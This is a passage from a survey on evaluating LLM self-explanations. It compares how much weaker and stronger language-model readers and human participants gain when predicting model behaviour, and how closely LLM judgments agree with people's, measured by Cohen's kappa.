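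*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that a weaker language model gained about 30 points from self-explanations, a stronger one about 15, and the 28 human participants 2. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' averages cover explanations from three systems, while people saw only GPT-4's. The models also had to decide first whether the answer could be inferred at all, and some of their gain may have come from attempting more questions.

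Changing the reader can reverse the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained their two models on explanations backed by experiments, hoping to improve the models' accounts of themselves. The trained models' explanations helped weak readers but hurt strong ones. They contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong, though the errors could do little harm to weak readers.

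A capable reader can have the opposite effect and make a poor explanation look good, because it may already know the answer or pick up cues that people would miss. STRIPE-X's results on film reviews show that explanations from language models can contain such cues. A high score from a language model therefore shows that the explanation contains usable information, much as a linear probe's high accuracy does for a representation, but people may not be able to use that information.

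Wording seems to affect language models in ways that are hard to anticipate. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the sentence from the passage that had most influenced the model's answer. Quoting it in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but the gain was only about 2 points when another language model rewrote the selected evidence as a more fluent sentence. The rewriting may have lost useful detail, but a person could presumably have read either version easily.

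### How closely language models match human readers

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.486 versus 0.504), while GPT-3.5 agreed with them less (0.339). When the task was to pick the preferred reply, agreement was lower, at 0.265 among people and 0.296 between GPT-4 and people.

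These figures are encouraging, but they measure agreement about what an explanation implies. Agreement about what the model will actually answer seems to be lower. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the language-model reader's yes-or-no predictions matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, so reading the same explanations did not bring the predictions closer together. Either rate would give a kappa of about 0.2 if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

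People and language models could agree on most single predictions and still rank explanations differently, because the ranking depends on how much each explanation improves a reader's predictions. Hase et al. found that T5 and human readers often gained from different explanations. T5 is small by current standards, and a newer model might match people more closely. But Mayne et al. and Karvonen et al. used only language models as readers, and Hong and Roth say it is still an open question how closely such results match human understanding.
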